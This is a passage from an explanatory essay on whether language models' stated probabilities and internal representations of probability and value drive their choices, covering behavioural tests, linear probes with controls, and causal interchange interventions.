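| GPT-5, high effort | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

Monotonicity held strictly in 9 of the 16 combinations, meaning choices reliably shifted in the right direction at every step where they changed. In six others, the data couldn't rule out a step with no shift. Llama clearly violated monotonicity on fever, but only slightly.

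Noise in the reports may cause some of the failures of sufficiency. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If a model acts on an estimate of 30% but reports 20% one time and 40% another, its action will carry information that a single report lacks. Averaging several reports would help show how many of the failures come from noise. Poor calibration is a less likely explanation, because sufficiency still failed after the researchers adjusted the stated probabilities to match how often patients were ill.

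A small sufficiency failure also doesn't always mean that a model's stated probabilities guide its choices. A model that defers for every patient passes sufficiency automatically, because an action that never varies carries no information about who has the disease. On diabetes, no model showed strict monotonicity, and for GPT-5 with minimal effort the action added nothing to predictions of who had it. Both results would occur if the choices hardly varied.

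Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the stated probabilities changed when the prompt explained how they would be scored. The scoring rule rewarded honest estimates, so a model with a stable belief should have given the same answer. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the differences were about as large as the usual variation between repeated answers. Llama's answers typically changed by about 22 points, more than twice its usual variation, so it is hard to tell which of its answers reflected its belief.

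### Whether the probabilities are coherent

Stated probabilities can also conflict with each other. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a patient has high blood pressure, a 50% chance of heart disease if the patient does, and a 20% chance if not. Its overall probability of heart disease should be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 32%. If the model states 25% when asked directly, its probabilities are incoherent.

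The language models usually made much larger errors on tests of this kind than a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. No language model was consistently best, and those that did well on sufficiency and monotonicity didn't necessarily do well here.

Whether a model's stated probabilities are coherent with each other is a separate question from whether they guide its choices. An incoherent model might act on 25% when the blood pressure is missing, 50% when it is high, and 20% when it is normal. Each decision would follow from the probability it states in that situation, even though the three probabilities don't fit together. Another model might state coherent probabilities but ignore them whenever it makes a decision.

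Incoherent probabilities are stronger evidence against a model being an ideal reasoner than against it explicitly maximising expected utility, because a model can multiply an incoherent probability by a utility as easily as a coherent one. Serious incoherence could still lead the model to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

### Accepting and declining contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, by Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut, tested models on contracts much like the one above. Each model received a series of nine offers to write a piece of code, earning $1 for a correct answer and losing $1 for a wrong one. Barkan and colleagues arranged the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined.

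All the models were overconfident, and continued to predict success more than half the time even after repeated failures. But their decisions closely followed their stated confidence. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues found the confidence threshold that best separated the offers a model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly classified nearly all decisions. The decisions were roughly rational given the models' estimates, but not the best available, because those estimates were too high.

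The thresholds also imply a utility function. An agent is indifferent about an offer exactly at its threshold *t*, so if its profit so far is *w* dollars,

$$t\,u(w+1) + (1-t)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

If we set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1, a threshold of 75% at zero profit gives 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × *u*(−1) = 0, so *u*(−1) = −3, which means that losing the first dollar is three times as bad as gaining a dollar is good. All the fitted functions were risk-averse. Risk aversion helps to explain why Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts after some failures even though its stated confidence fell only a little, since a small drop in confidence can put many offers below a high threshold.

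Barkan and colleagues also checked that the fitted utilities always rose with profit, as they should for an agent that wants money, but this adds no evidence because the formula gives a rising function for any thresholds strictly between 0% and 100%. A real test would change the stakes. If the threshold were 75% both at zero profit and after earning $1, then *u*(2) would be 1.33. The agent should then accept a contract that earns $2 if it succeeds and loses $1 if it fails whenever its confidence is above 3/4.33, or 69%. A model that always used a 75% threshold would reject this contract at 72% confidence, even though accepting would give higher expected utility under the fitted function.

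The close match between confidence and decision is also less impressive because the model gave both in the same reply, confidence first. It was instructed to decline if it wasn't confident of success, so it could have compared the number it had just written with some cut-off, without weighing gains against losses.

### Inferring beliefs and losses together

A researcher can also use a model's stated probabilities to work out what values its choices imply. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, by four of the six researchers behind the sufficiency test, does this for the same models and medical tasks. It represents each model's values as three unknown penalties, for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. For example, these might be 1, 4 and 0.5.

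| Stated risk | Expected cost of diagnosing | Expected cost of ruling out | Cost of deferring | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Rule out |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | Diagnose |

The researchers find the costs that best predict the model's choices, allowing for some randomness. Only the ratios between costs matter, because doubling all the costs and the amount of randomness gives the same predictions. They then count how often the model chose the best action according to its stated probability and its fitted costs. The next table compares these results with the costs a model reported when asked, and with results from a version of the task in which the prompt included the probability the model had stated earlier.

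| Model | Costs the model reported | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models were poor at reporting the trade-offs behind their own choices. The fitted costs matched those choices much better, but the scores in the middle column are hard to interpret without a comparison, because some models deferred in almost every case. A rule of always deferring would match those models' choices nearly as well.

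The last column shows that models can apply a probability very consistently when they are given one. But giving them the probability also changed the fitted utilities. The models deferred less, as if deferring had become worse compared with making a mistake. This is a problem for explicit maximisation, which requires that a probability can change while the utilities stay the same.

The researchers tested this separation by putting the true probability of illness in the prompt. Using the costs already fitted, they predicted how much the better information would reduce each model's losses. The predictions had a slightly negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual reductions. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers fitted new costs to the new decisions, but they were then using the same decisions to fit the costs and to test them.

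Changing the costs worked better. When the prompt specified how bad each kind of mistake was, predictions that held the stated beliefs fixed correlated at 0.56 with the real improvements. The models usually moved towards the specified costs, though they often fell short or overshot, and sometimes moved the wrong way. The difference may arise because a probability in the prompt turns a clinical judgement into something like a textbook exercise, which the model solves by a different method.

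### What happens when the stakes change

If models use probabilities as expected utility requires, changing the payoffs should change how likely success must be before they act. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, varied the threshold in three ways. A prompt might tell the model to act if an event was more than 33% likely, state that missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet at two-to-one odds. All three give the same threshold as the contract that pays 10 and costs 5.

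Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each of a set of cases from medicine, a social deduction game and the prediction of social science experiments. They tried to explain all 16 answers with a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, beliefs inferred only from probability questions correctly ranked pairs of cases on the decision questions about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. A second hidden number didn't detectably improve the predictions. The method also predicted decisions in one of the three framings after learning from the other two. Weaker models were much less predictable, especially across framings.

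This is better evidence than the contract experiment, because one estimate explains decisions with different thresholds. The analysis also allows for noise in each report, which the sufficiency test does not. A single hidden estimate can therefore predict a model's choices despite the small but universal failures of sufficiency, because the stated probability can be an imperfect measure of that estimate.

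*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a much less favourable result when models could either answer a question or abstain. The researchers varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100. If a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns nothing, the model should answer above 9% confidence at the lowest penalty and only above 99% at the highest. The models' stated confidence didn't change significantly, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But their rate of abstaining didn't change significantly either, when it should have risen with the penalty. At high penalties, they lost far more than they would have by applying a simple rule to their own stated confidence.

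The models Smolin and Wilder tested estimated the probability of events in the world, while the models facing penalties estimated the probability that their own answers were correct. Training that rewards attempts at hard questions could make models answer out of habit, even when the penalty for a wrong answer makes it unwise, although neither study tests this explanation. A model that uses its estimates in one kind of decision may not use them in another.

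A stated confidence may also express something other than the probability of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares how well confidence predicts correctness with how well it predicts whether the model later commits to its answer or abstains. Confidence predicted commitment better, which could mean that "80% confident" describes how inclined the model is to give the answer, and so is closer to an action probability than an outcome probability. But the same pattern would appear if the model were overconfident and acted faithfully on its beliefs, as the models with coding contracts seem to have done.

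### The rivals that remain

These experiments suggest that the stronger models' stated probabilities are probably related to their choices, at least in medical decisions and similar tasks. They don't show that the models multiply those probabilities by utilities. When the payoffs are fixed, a model can make the same choices as an expected utility maximiser by following a learned rule such as "diagnose if the probability is above 40%", without a separate measure of how bad each mistake is.

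Varying the payoffs rules out a single fixed cut-off, but a model can calculate a new cut-off from the numbers in the prompt, using the experimenter's values instead of its own. A table of learned cut-offs for familiar odds could also supply the right one in many cases.

Another rival explanation is that the model relies on a general impression of how worrying a case is. Such an impression could produce both a high stated probability and a diagnosis of illness, and so pass the tests of sufficiency and monotonicity, while mixing the chance of illness with its seriousness. A researcher could separate the two by telling the model, in words, that another doctor will catch any missed case tomorrow and treat it without harm. This doesn't change the chance that the patient is ill, so the stated probability should stay the same, but the probability required for a diagnosis of illness should rise.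 If the stated probability falls as well, it probably reflects how worrying the case seems.

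## Finding probability and value inside the model

A researcher can probe the model for two separate quantities, one that tracks the probability of an outcome and another that tracks its value, to rule out the possibility that the model represents only a single general impression of each case. Most work of this kind uses open models because outsiders can rarely read the activations of commercial ones.

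### Options that separate the parts

If the more likely prizes in a test set also tend to be more valuable, a probe trained to find probability may find value instead. A researcher can prevent this by pairing every probability with every prize. For example, probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and prizes worth 10 and 40 give four options.

| Chance of winning | Value of prize | Expected value | Best fit from adding chance and value |
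|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | −2.5 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 27.5 |

The two options with an expected value of 8 are the most useful for telling the probes apart. A probe for expected value should give the same reading for both, a probe for probability should give 0.2 and 0.8, and a probe for value should give 40 and 10. Across all four options, probability and value are uncorrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.65 with expected value. A probe for probability could therefore look moderately successful even if the network represented only expected value.

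It is also easy to conclude wrongly that a network computes expected value. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of activations, so if the network represents chance and value separately, the probe can add them. The last column shows the best approximation of this kind, which is 25 times the chance plus half the value, minus 12.5. It accounts for 85% of the variation in expected value, although neither the network nor the probe has multiplied chance by value. A probe that predicts expected value well is therefore weak evidence that the network computes it.

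A real test set needs more than two levels of each quantity, because with only two, a probe that just distinguishes "high" from "low" would pass. It should also describe the prizes in words, and their utilities should be estimated from the model's own choices.

### Training a probe

A transformer carries information about each token from layer to layer in a list of numbers called the residual stream. In Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 32 layers, the list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe for probability estimates

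$$\hat{p} = w \cdot x + b$$

where *x* is the list of activations at a chosen layer and token, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. Training picks the *w* and *b* that make the squared errors small, usually with a penalty on large weights. The researcher then trains a second probe for value on the same activations.

A linear probe with 4,096 weights and only 1,000 examples can usually match any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Its score on those examples is therefore uninformative, and the researcher has to test it on options that were not used in training. These should include new prizes and new odds, because a kayak at 60% is a weak test of a probe trained on kayaks at 50% and 70%. A common score is *R*², the share of the variation in the labels that the probe predicts. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing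 the average.

Each probe should also ignore the other quantity, so its reading should stay the same when only that quantity changes.

### Controls

Even on new options, a probe can succeed by learning the task itself rather than by reading the answer from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied this problem in probes for linguistic properties such as parts of speech. It used control tasks that gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a probe could do well on such a task only by learning the labels itself. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

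In a test for value, the control could assign each prize a random number, so that a kayak is always 12 and a mug always 31. If the probe predicts these numbers nearly as well as it predicts the real utilities, it may only have learned to recognise the prizes.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task, in which each word is given a random label. The network could also contribute, because it has to represent which word it is reading, and the label depends only on the word. The paper's own method scored 74% on random parts of speech, about 20 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests suggested that the method was highly selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already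 had the activations. This penalises a probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule, and so fits the idea that explicit information should take little further work to use.

Scrambling can also target a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning would work when transferred to another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising a state's position. One control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. A test for value could likewise shuffle utilities only among prizes of the same kind. A probe that had learned only that holidays are good and fines are bad would do as well on the shuffled utilities as on the real ones.

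Sentiment and familiarity are confounds for value, because people write warmly and often about things they like. The test set should include outcomes that separate them from value. "A cheerful letter announces that your flight is cancelled" has pleasant wording and a bad outcome, while an obscure medicine may be worth more than a famous chocolate bar. A researcher can also train a comparison probe on a text encoder, a separate network that summarises text as numbers but makes no choices. If this probe does as well as the one trained on the model, the content of the description may be enough to explain the result.

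The probes should also work in new formats and domains. A probability probe trained on percentages should give the correct value for "four in five", for drawing red from a bag of eight red balls and two blue ones, and perhaps for a medical case.

Finally, the researcher should test the probe on options that the model reads about without having to choose between them, such as a gamble in a news story it is translating. When a model is about to answer "A", its activations reflect that answer, so a probe may detect the answer instead of the option's value. Success on the news story would show that the probe works even when the model isn't about to choose. Failure would be ambiguous, because an explicit maximiser doesn't have to evaluate options when it has no decision to make.

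### Representations of value

Mazeika and colleagues looked for their fitted utilities inside the models by training linear probes to predict each outcome's average utility and variance from the activations it produced. They then used those predictions to work out which of two outcomes the model would choose. In larger models, this was almost as accurate as using the fitted utilities. The activations therefore contain enough information to recover the ranking. But larger models also represent more about what each outcome is, so a probe might recover much of the ranking from information such as whether an outcome is a cured disease or a mug, rather than from a representation of utility.

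Changing what a model prefers while keeping the options the same can help distinguish activations that represent an option's value from those that represent its description. An online report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, did this with Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 10,000 that ranged from maths problems to harmful requests. The researchers fitted utilities to these choices and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations halfway through the network. The activations came from the model reading a single task, so the probe couldn't rely on the model preparing to answer "A" or "B".

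The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the fitted utilities on new tasks, and 0.82 on topics that the researchers had left out of the training. On those topics, a probe on a text encoder reached 0.35. The researchers then gave the model instructions such as "You hate cheese". On tasks about the subjects of these instructions, changes in the probe's reading had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. Utilities fitted under instructions like these had a correlation of only 0.11 with the old ones, but the original probe still predicted them with a correlation of 0.63.

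The results were more mixed when the model played a character whose tastes were less directly stated.

| Character | Correlation between the original probe's predictions and the character's utilities |
|---|---|
| A practical Midwesterner | 0.74 |
| A devotee of beauty who finds maths repulsive | 0.73 |
| A villain | 0.38 |
| A sadist | −0.16 |

The probe follows many changes in preference, so it isn't just detecting types of task. But a researcher can't assume it measures value for every character the model might play, because it fails on the sadist.

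Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, extended this work to a second model, Qwen 3.5 122B, and used a stronger text encoder for comparison. In one test, they wrote harmful and harmless responses into Gemma's side of a conversation and applied the probe. It scored the harmless responses higher when Gemma was acting as its usual assistant and the harmful ones higher when Gemma was playing an evil character. The probe on the text encoder scored the harmless responses higher in both cases. This makes it less likely that the Gemma probe was only reading the content of the conversation.

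Some evidence suggests that the quantity affects the model's choices. In the online report, the researchers steered the model by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. On 300 pairs where the model was fairly undecided, this shifted its choices by about 17%, while random directions had no effect on average. Gilg and colleagues later steered the same model at layer 23 and moved the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 1% to 99%. They found no comparable effect in Qwen. In Gemma, the probe generalised best at layer 32, so the layer where a value is easiest to read may not be the one where changing it has the most effect.

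It is less clear whether the quantity is a utility in the sense that expected utility requires. The model was choosing between tasks for itself to do, so the probe could have found a stored score for each action, like a Q-network's, without any separate value for the action's outcome. Gilg and colleagues also found that the same probe separated true statements from false ones, by nearly two standard deviations in Gemma. They count this as a success for the probe, but it is also a reason to doubt that the probe measures utility. A direction that responds to both liking and truth may measure something like general approval, which would mix how good an outcome is with how likely it is. Lu, Song and Wang, whom they cite, had earlier found a single axis of this kind in another model. The four options in the first table would help test for this mixing, because a probe for the prize's value should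 give the same reading at a 20% chance as at an 80% chance.

A value probe might also succeed by picking up emotional content. According to Gilg and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing its activations on stories about different emotions. These directions affected what the model wrote. A researcher with these directions could remove them from the activations and check whether the value probe still worked.

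### Reward signals and internal confidence

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for an internal forecast of success by training probes on models solving maths problems. They defined the value of a partly written answer as the reward the model could expect if it continued, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A probe that used less than 1% of the neurons in a layer predicted success about as well as one that used them all. They call the neurons in this small subset "value neurons".

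With rewards of 1 and 0, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct has a value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is the same as its chance of being correct. The neurons could therefore equally represent the model's confidence. To distinguish the two, a researcher could tell the model that a correct answer earns 10 points instead of 1. A confidence signal should stay at 0.7, while a value signal should rise towards 7.

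Either kind of signal would let someone studying the coding contracts from the previous section read the model's confidence before it stated a number. The signal would also be closer to an outcome probability than a next-token probability is, because it concerns whether the finished answer will be right.

When Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of these neurons to zero, one layer at a time, accuracy on one set of maths problems fell from 75% to an average of 20% across the four layers they tried. Removing random neurons made almost no difference. Removing the value neurons from one layer left factual recall largely intact, which suggests that the damage was not completely general. But they caution that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and they don't treat the experiment as conclusive.

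They also found neurons that track changes in the forecast. In reinforcement learning, the temporal-difference error measures how much better or worse things look after a step:

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

Here *V* is the value, *sₜ* is the answer written so far, and *γ* discounts later rewards. If a paragraph of reasoning raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7 and *γ* is 1, the error is 0.4. Xu and colleagues called the neurons that predict this error "dopamine neurons", after brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards.

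A temporal-difference error doesn't have to involve reward. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports similar errors in a model that had learned only to predict text. In one task, the model had to learn the structure of a graph, and the error could help it predict which points would come up later. A researcher who finds such an error therefore has to establish what the model is forecasting.

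### Beliefs about hidden states

The clearest evidence of probabilities inside transformers comes from sequences whose source is known exactly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. Someone who knows the process but sees only the tokens can work out the probability of each hidden state, and this set of probabilities is called a belief state.

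One simple process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit forever. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 can be sure that the random bit is next. An observer who sees 1 then 0 should give equal chances to the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 being next. Both should give a 50% chance that the next token is a 1, but their different beliefs about where they are in the sequence lead to different predictions for the token after that. The first observer should be certain it will be a 0, while the second should give a 0 a 25% chance.

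Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token of processes like this one, and found that a linear map from the activations could recover the belief states. For a process in which many beliefs imply the same next token, distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an *R*² of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. When they shuffled the beliefs in another process, the linear map recovered no structure. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) attributes such patterns to a form of belief updating carried out by attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens.

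Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found similar representations in six ordinary open language models. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99, far better than they predicted shuffled or random beliefs. For two of the four process families, the activations also predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did. For another family, the beliefs and the next-token probabilities contain the same information, so no linear probe could have distinguished them.

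Balcells and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the models approximate optimal Bayesian prediction. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), Dai, Gao and colleagues argue instead that language models rely on statistics of a limited number of recent tokens. They edited the activations of a smaller Qwen model to match the internal quantities of several algorithms. Overall, the edits based on an algorithm that used a short window of tokens had the strongest effect on the model's predictions.

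The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because in Balcells and colleagues' own tests the Qwen model was typically about as accurate as a predictor that used only the last three to five tokens. Its activations did hold more information than its predictions showed. The disagreement matters little for expected utility, since the calculation doesn't require optimal probabilities.

### Probabilities of what an action would cause

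A belief about the hidden state of a sequence is still not an outcome probability, because the model's predictions in these experiments did not affect how the sequence continued.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) come closer by training small transformers on pairs of simulated agents that respond to each other. Linear probes recovered a separate belief about each agent's hidden state, with an *R*² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief taken from another sequence changed the predictions almost exactly as it should. Separate beliefs also need fewer dimensions than a joint representation: 10 rather than up to 26 when each agent has three hidden states and there are three possible signals.

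These representations contain information about how an agent would respond to different inputs, which is similar to information about what would happen after different actions. But the transformer was only predicting the two agents and made no choices of its own. We would need a separate test to find out whether a language model represents the results of its own possible actions in this way.

A test for whether a model represents the chance of winning a gamble has to rule out that it is instead detecting the model's probability of answering "A", which tends to rise when A offers better odds. One way to separate the two is to ask the model to pick the worse gamble. If A is the better gamble, with an 80% chance of winning, the probability of answering "A" should fall, but the represented chance of winning with A should stay at 80%.

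A harder problem is that predicting text and predicting the results of an action can require different probabilities. Suppose experts win 90% of the time and novices 20%, whichever gamble they take, but experts usually take A and novices usually take B. If a story mentions that a stranger took A, a good predictor of text should raise its estimate that the stranger will win, because the choice suggests expertise. But the probability that the action causes a win should be the same for both gambles, because the choice does not affect the stranger's skill. Decision theorists disagree about which probability P(*o* | *a*) should be in such cases, so a researcher should say which one a probe has found.

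### What a successful probe establishes

Suppose a researcher finds probability and value in the same layer, each unaffected by the other, and both probes pass the controls. This would meet the requirement for presence and show that the network has not yet reduced each option to a single score at that layer. The finding is more informative if the model had to infer the probability from evidence, or if no prompt mentioned the value. If the prompt contains "80%", almost any competent language model will represent that number somewhere, because it has to represent the text it reads.

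The main objection remains that a probe may find information the model never uses, and Dai and colleagues found clear cases of this. In the first few layers of the Qwen model, a probe could recover beliefs about a process that required the model to track a hidden state over a long sequence. But replacing the activations in those layers with activations from another sequence did not move the model's predictions towards those implied by the other sequence. In OLMo-2-1B, the probe was also accurate, but replacing the activations failed completely.

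## Intervening to show that the parts are combined and decide the choice

To test whether a network uses the probability and value that probes can read from it, a researcher has to change one of them inside the network and compare the new choice with the one that expected utility predicts. Gilg and colleagues instead steered Gemma towards one option when it chose between tasks. This kind of steering can show that a direction in the activations affects choices, but not that the network multiplies a probability by a value, because the steering could make the model favour an option without changing either quantity.

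### The calculation as a causal model

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, developed a theory for comparing a network with a proposed algorithm. It treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for how each one depends on the others. For the choice between options A and B, the algorithm calculates

$$E_A = P_A \times U_A, \qquad E_B = P_B \times U_B$$

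and picks the option with the larger *E*. Here *P* is the chance of winning, *U* is the utility of the prize, and winning nothing has utility 0.

The researcher then proposes an alignment, which assigns each of the algorithm's variables to its own part of the network. It might assign *P_B* to one group of directions in the layer 12 activations and *U_B* to another, and leave most of the network unassigned. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing any of these parts affects the network's output in the same way that changing the matching variable affects the algorithm's output.

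Researchers usually make the change with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one decision, called the source, and record the activations thought to hold *P_B*. They then run it on another decision, called the base, replace the corresponding activations with the recorded ones, and let the network finish. Because the network produced the new values itself, they don't need to know how it encodes "70%".

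In the base decision, A offers an 80% chance of a prize worth 10 and B a 50% chance of a prize worth 14, so their expected utilities are 8 and 7. If the source decision gives B a 70% chance, the swap should raise B's expected utility to 0.7 × 14 = 9.8, and the model should switch to B. If the source gives B a 55% chance, B's expected utility should rise only to 7.7, and the model should stay with A. The switch should come at 8/14, or about 57%. An intervention that just pushed the model towards B might make it choose B in both cases.

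The other numbers in the source matter too. Suppose B's prize in the source is only 5, so B is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and the model picks A there, as it does in the base. If the model follows the algorithm, it will still pick B after the swap. If the recorded activations held B's overall worth instead, the swap would lower that worth from 7 to 3.5 and the model would keep picking A, as it would if they held the answer itself.

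Geiger and colleagues illustrate their theory with a task that has the same useful feature. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". With a square and a triangle followed by two triangles, only the second pair matches, so the answer is also "false". If we copy the second input's result for the first pair into the computation on the first input, that computation has "no match" for both pairs, and the answer becomes "true". Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to work this way and confirmed that it agreed with the algorithm on every possible swap.

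For a trained network, the agreement is rarely perfect, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. This score needs a baseline, because if only a fifth of the swaps should change the choice, an intervention that does nothing will score 80%. It is better to report separate scores for the swaps that should change the choice and those that shouldn't. Researchers can also test only a sample of the huge number of possible swaps, and stopping when the score looks good would inflate it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops statistical guarantees that hold no matter when the researcher stops sampling.

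Researchers usually don't know in advance which activations hold *P_B*, and the information may be spread over thousands of neurons. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a method called distributed alignment search, which can be trained to locate it. The method rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps a few of those coordinates between source and base, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions, while the network stays fixed. The search therefore optimises for the result the researcher hopes to find, which causes several of the problems described later in this section.

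### Testing for multiplication

The researcher applies the earlier test for combination by raising B's chance by 0.2. If the network multiplies the chance by the prize's value, this adds 2.8 to B's expected utility when the prize is worth 14 and 0.4 when it is worth 2, instead of the same amount in both cases.

A single choice shows only which option the model prefers. To measure how much B's value to the model has changed, the researcher can replace A with a guaranteed prize and vary its value until the model is indifferent. If B offers a 50% chance of a prize worth 14, the model should be indifferent when A is worth 7 before the intervention and 9.8 after it. If B's prize is worth 2, the point of indifference should move from 1 to 1.4.

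The ratio of the two increases is a better test than their sizes, because the zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 3 and adding 5 changes the increases to 8.4 and 1.2, but the first is still seven times the second.

The test should also work when the researcher changes the prize's utility. Raising it by 10 should add 5 to the expected utility of an option with a 50% chance of winning and 1 to that of an option with a 10% chance. If the network has a separate state for *E_B*, the researcher can swap that as well. An *E_B* of 9 should have the same effect on the choice whether it came from a 90% chance of 10 or a 45% chance of 20.

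A network that adds the logarithms of chance and value would pass all these tests, so some options need more than one prize. If B gives a prize worth 10 half the time and one worth 4 the other half, as in the earlier example, raising the chance of the larger prize to 70% and lowering the other to 30% should raise B's expected utility from 7 to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The researcher has to change both chances together, because raising only the first would make them add up to 120%, and a network that has never been in such a state may do something unrelated to its normal calculation.

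### Testing how the model selects

The algorithm always chooses the option with the higher expected utility. A model could instead choose each option with probability proportional to its expected utility, or use softmax, the standard rule for converting logits into token probabilities, under which the odds depend on the difference between the options' expected utilities. The table shows how often each rule would choose A, assuming that one unit of utility adds one to the logit.

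| Worth of A | Worth of B | Takes the highest | In proportion | Standard logit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 100% | 53% | 73% |
| 8 | 4 | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| 18 | 17 | 100% | 51% | 73% |

Researchers can produce rows like these by swapping in different probabilities and values, then reading the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens "A" and "B". They shouldn't rely on the chosen token alone, because all three rules favour A in every row, and software that always picks the most probable token would output A under each of them.

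Noise in the comparison may explain why human choices vary in this way. That explanation is less plausible for a network processing a fixed prompt, because the network gives essentially the same token probabilities each time. If those probabilities follow the last column, the network computes expected utilities, but the software that picks the token makes the final selection. The system then maximises expected utility if the software takes the most probable token, and only tends towards doing so if the software samples.

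### Testing reuse

Suppose a researcher uses choices between two gambles for household objects to find a model's states for probability and value. To test whether the model reuses those states in other choices, the researcher should apply the same alignment, without retraining it, to choices about medicines, holidays or jobs. Training a new alignment for each subject would show only that the search can find one that works for that subject.

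Experimenters should also add options. If option C offers a 30% chance of a prize worth 20, its expected utility is 6, and the model should still choose A. If C's chance rises to 45%, its expected utility is 9, and the model should choose C. A network that compares only the first two options would fail this test, even if it multiplied probability by utility correctly for both.

The most demanding tests check whether an intervention also affects a different kind of decision. Replacing the internal value of a holiday with that of a mug should make the model less willing to gamble for the holiday, and also less willing to spend a budget on it or do a tedious task to earn it. If the swap affects only gambles, the model may have a good method for answering questions about gambles and other methods for everything else.

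### Criteria for a circuit

Interchange interventions test particular variables. Researchers also look for the whole set of components and connections that carries out a task, called a circuit. They commonly judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full network's behaviour when the rest of the network is switched off or replaced with uninformative activity. It is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the task. To test completeness, a researcher removes the same components from the circuit and from the full network and checks that performance falls equally in both. A circuit is minimal if removing any component worsens its performance, at least once the components that could stand in for it are gone.

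A faithful circuit may not be complete. If a network calculates expected utility in one set of components and has a memorised table of common gambles in another, the first set alone may reproduce nearly all the network's choices. Removing the multiplication step from that set would ruin the circuit's choices, but the full network would still choose well on common gambles. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) includes a similar check in its measure of error by also changing the parts that an explanation treats as having no effect.

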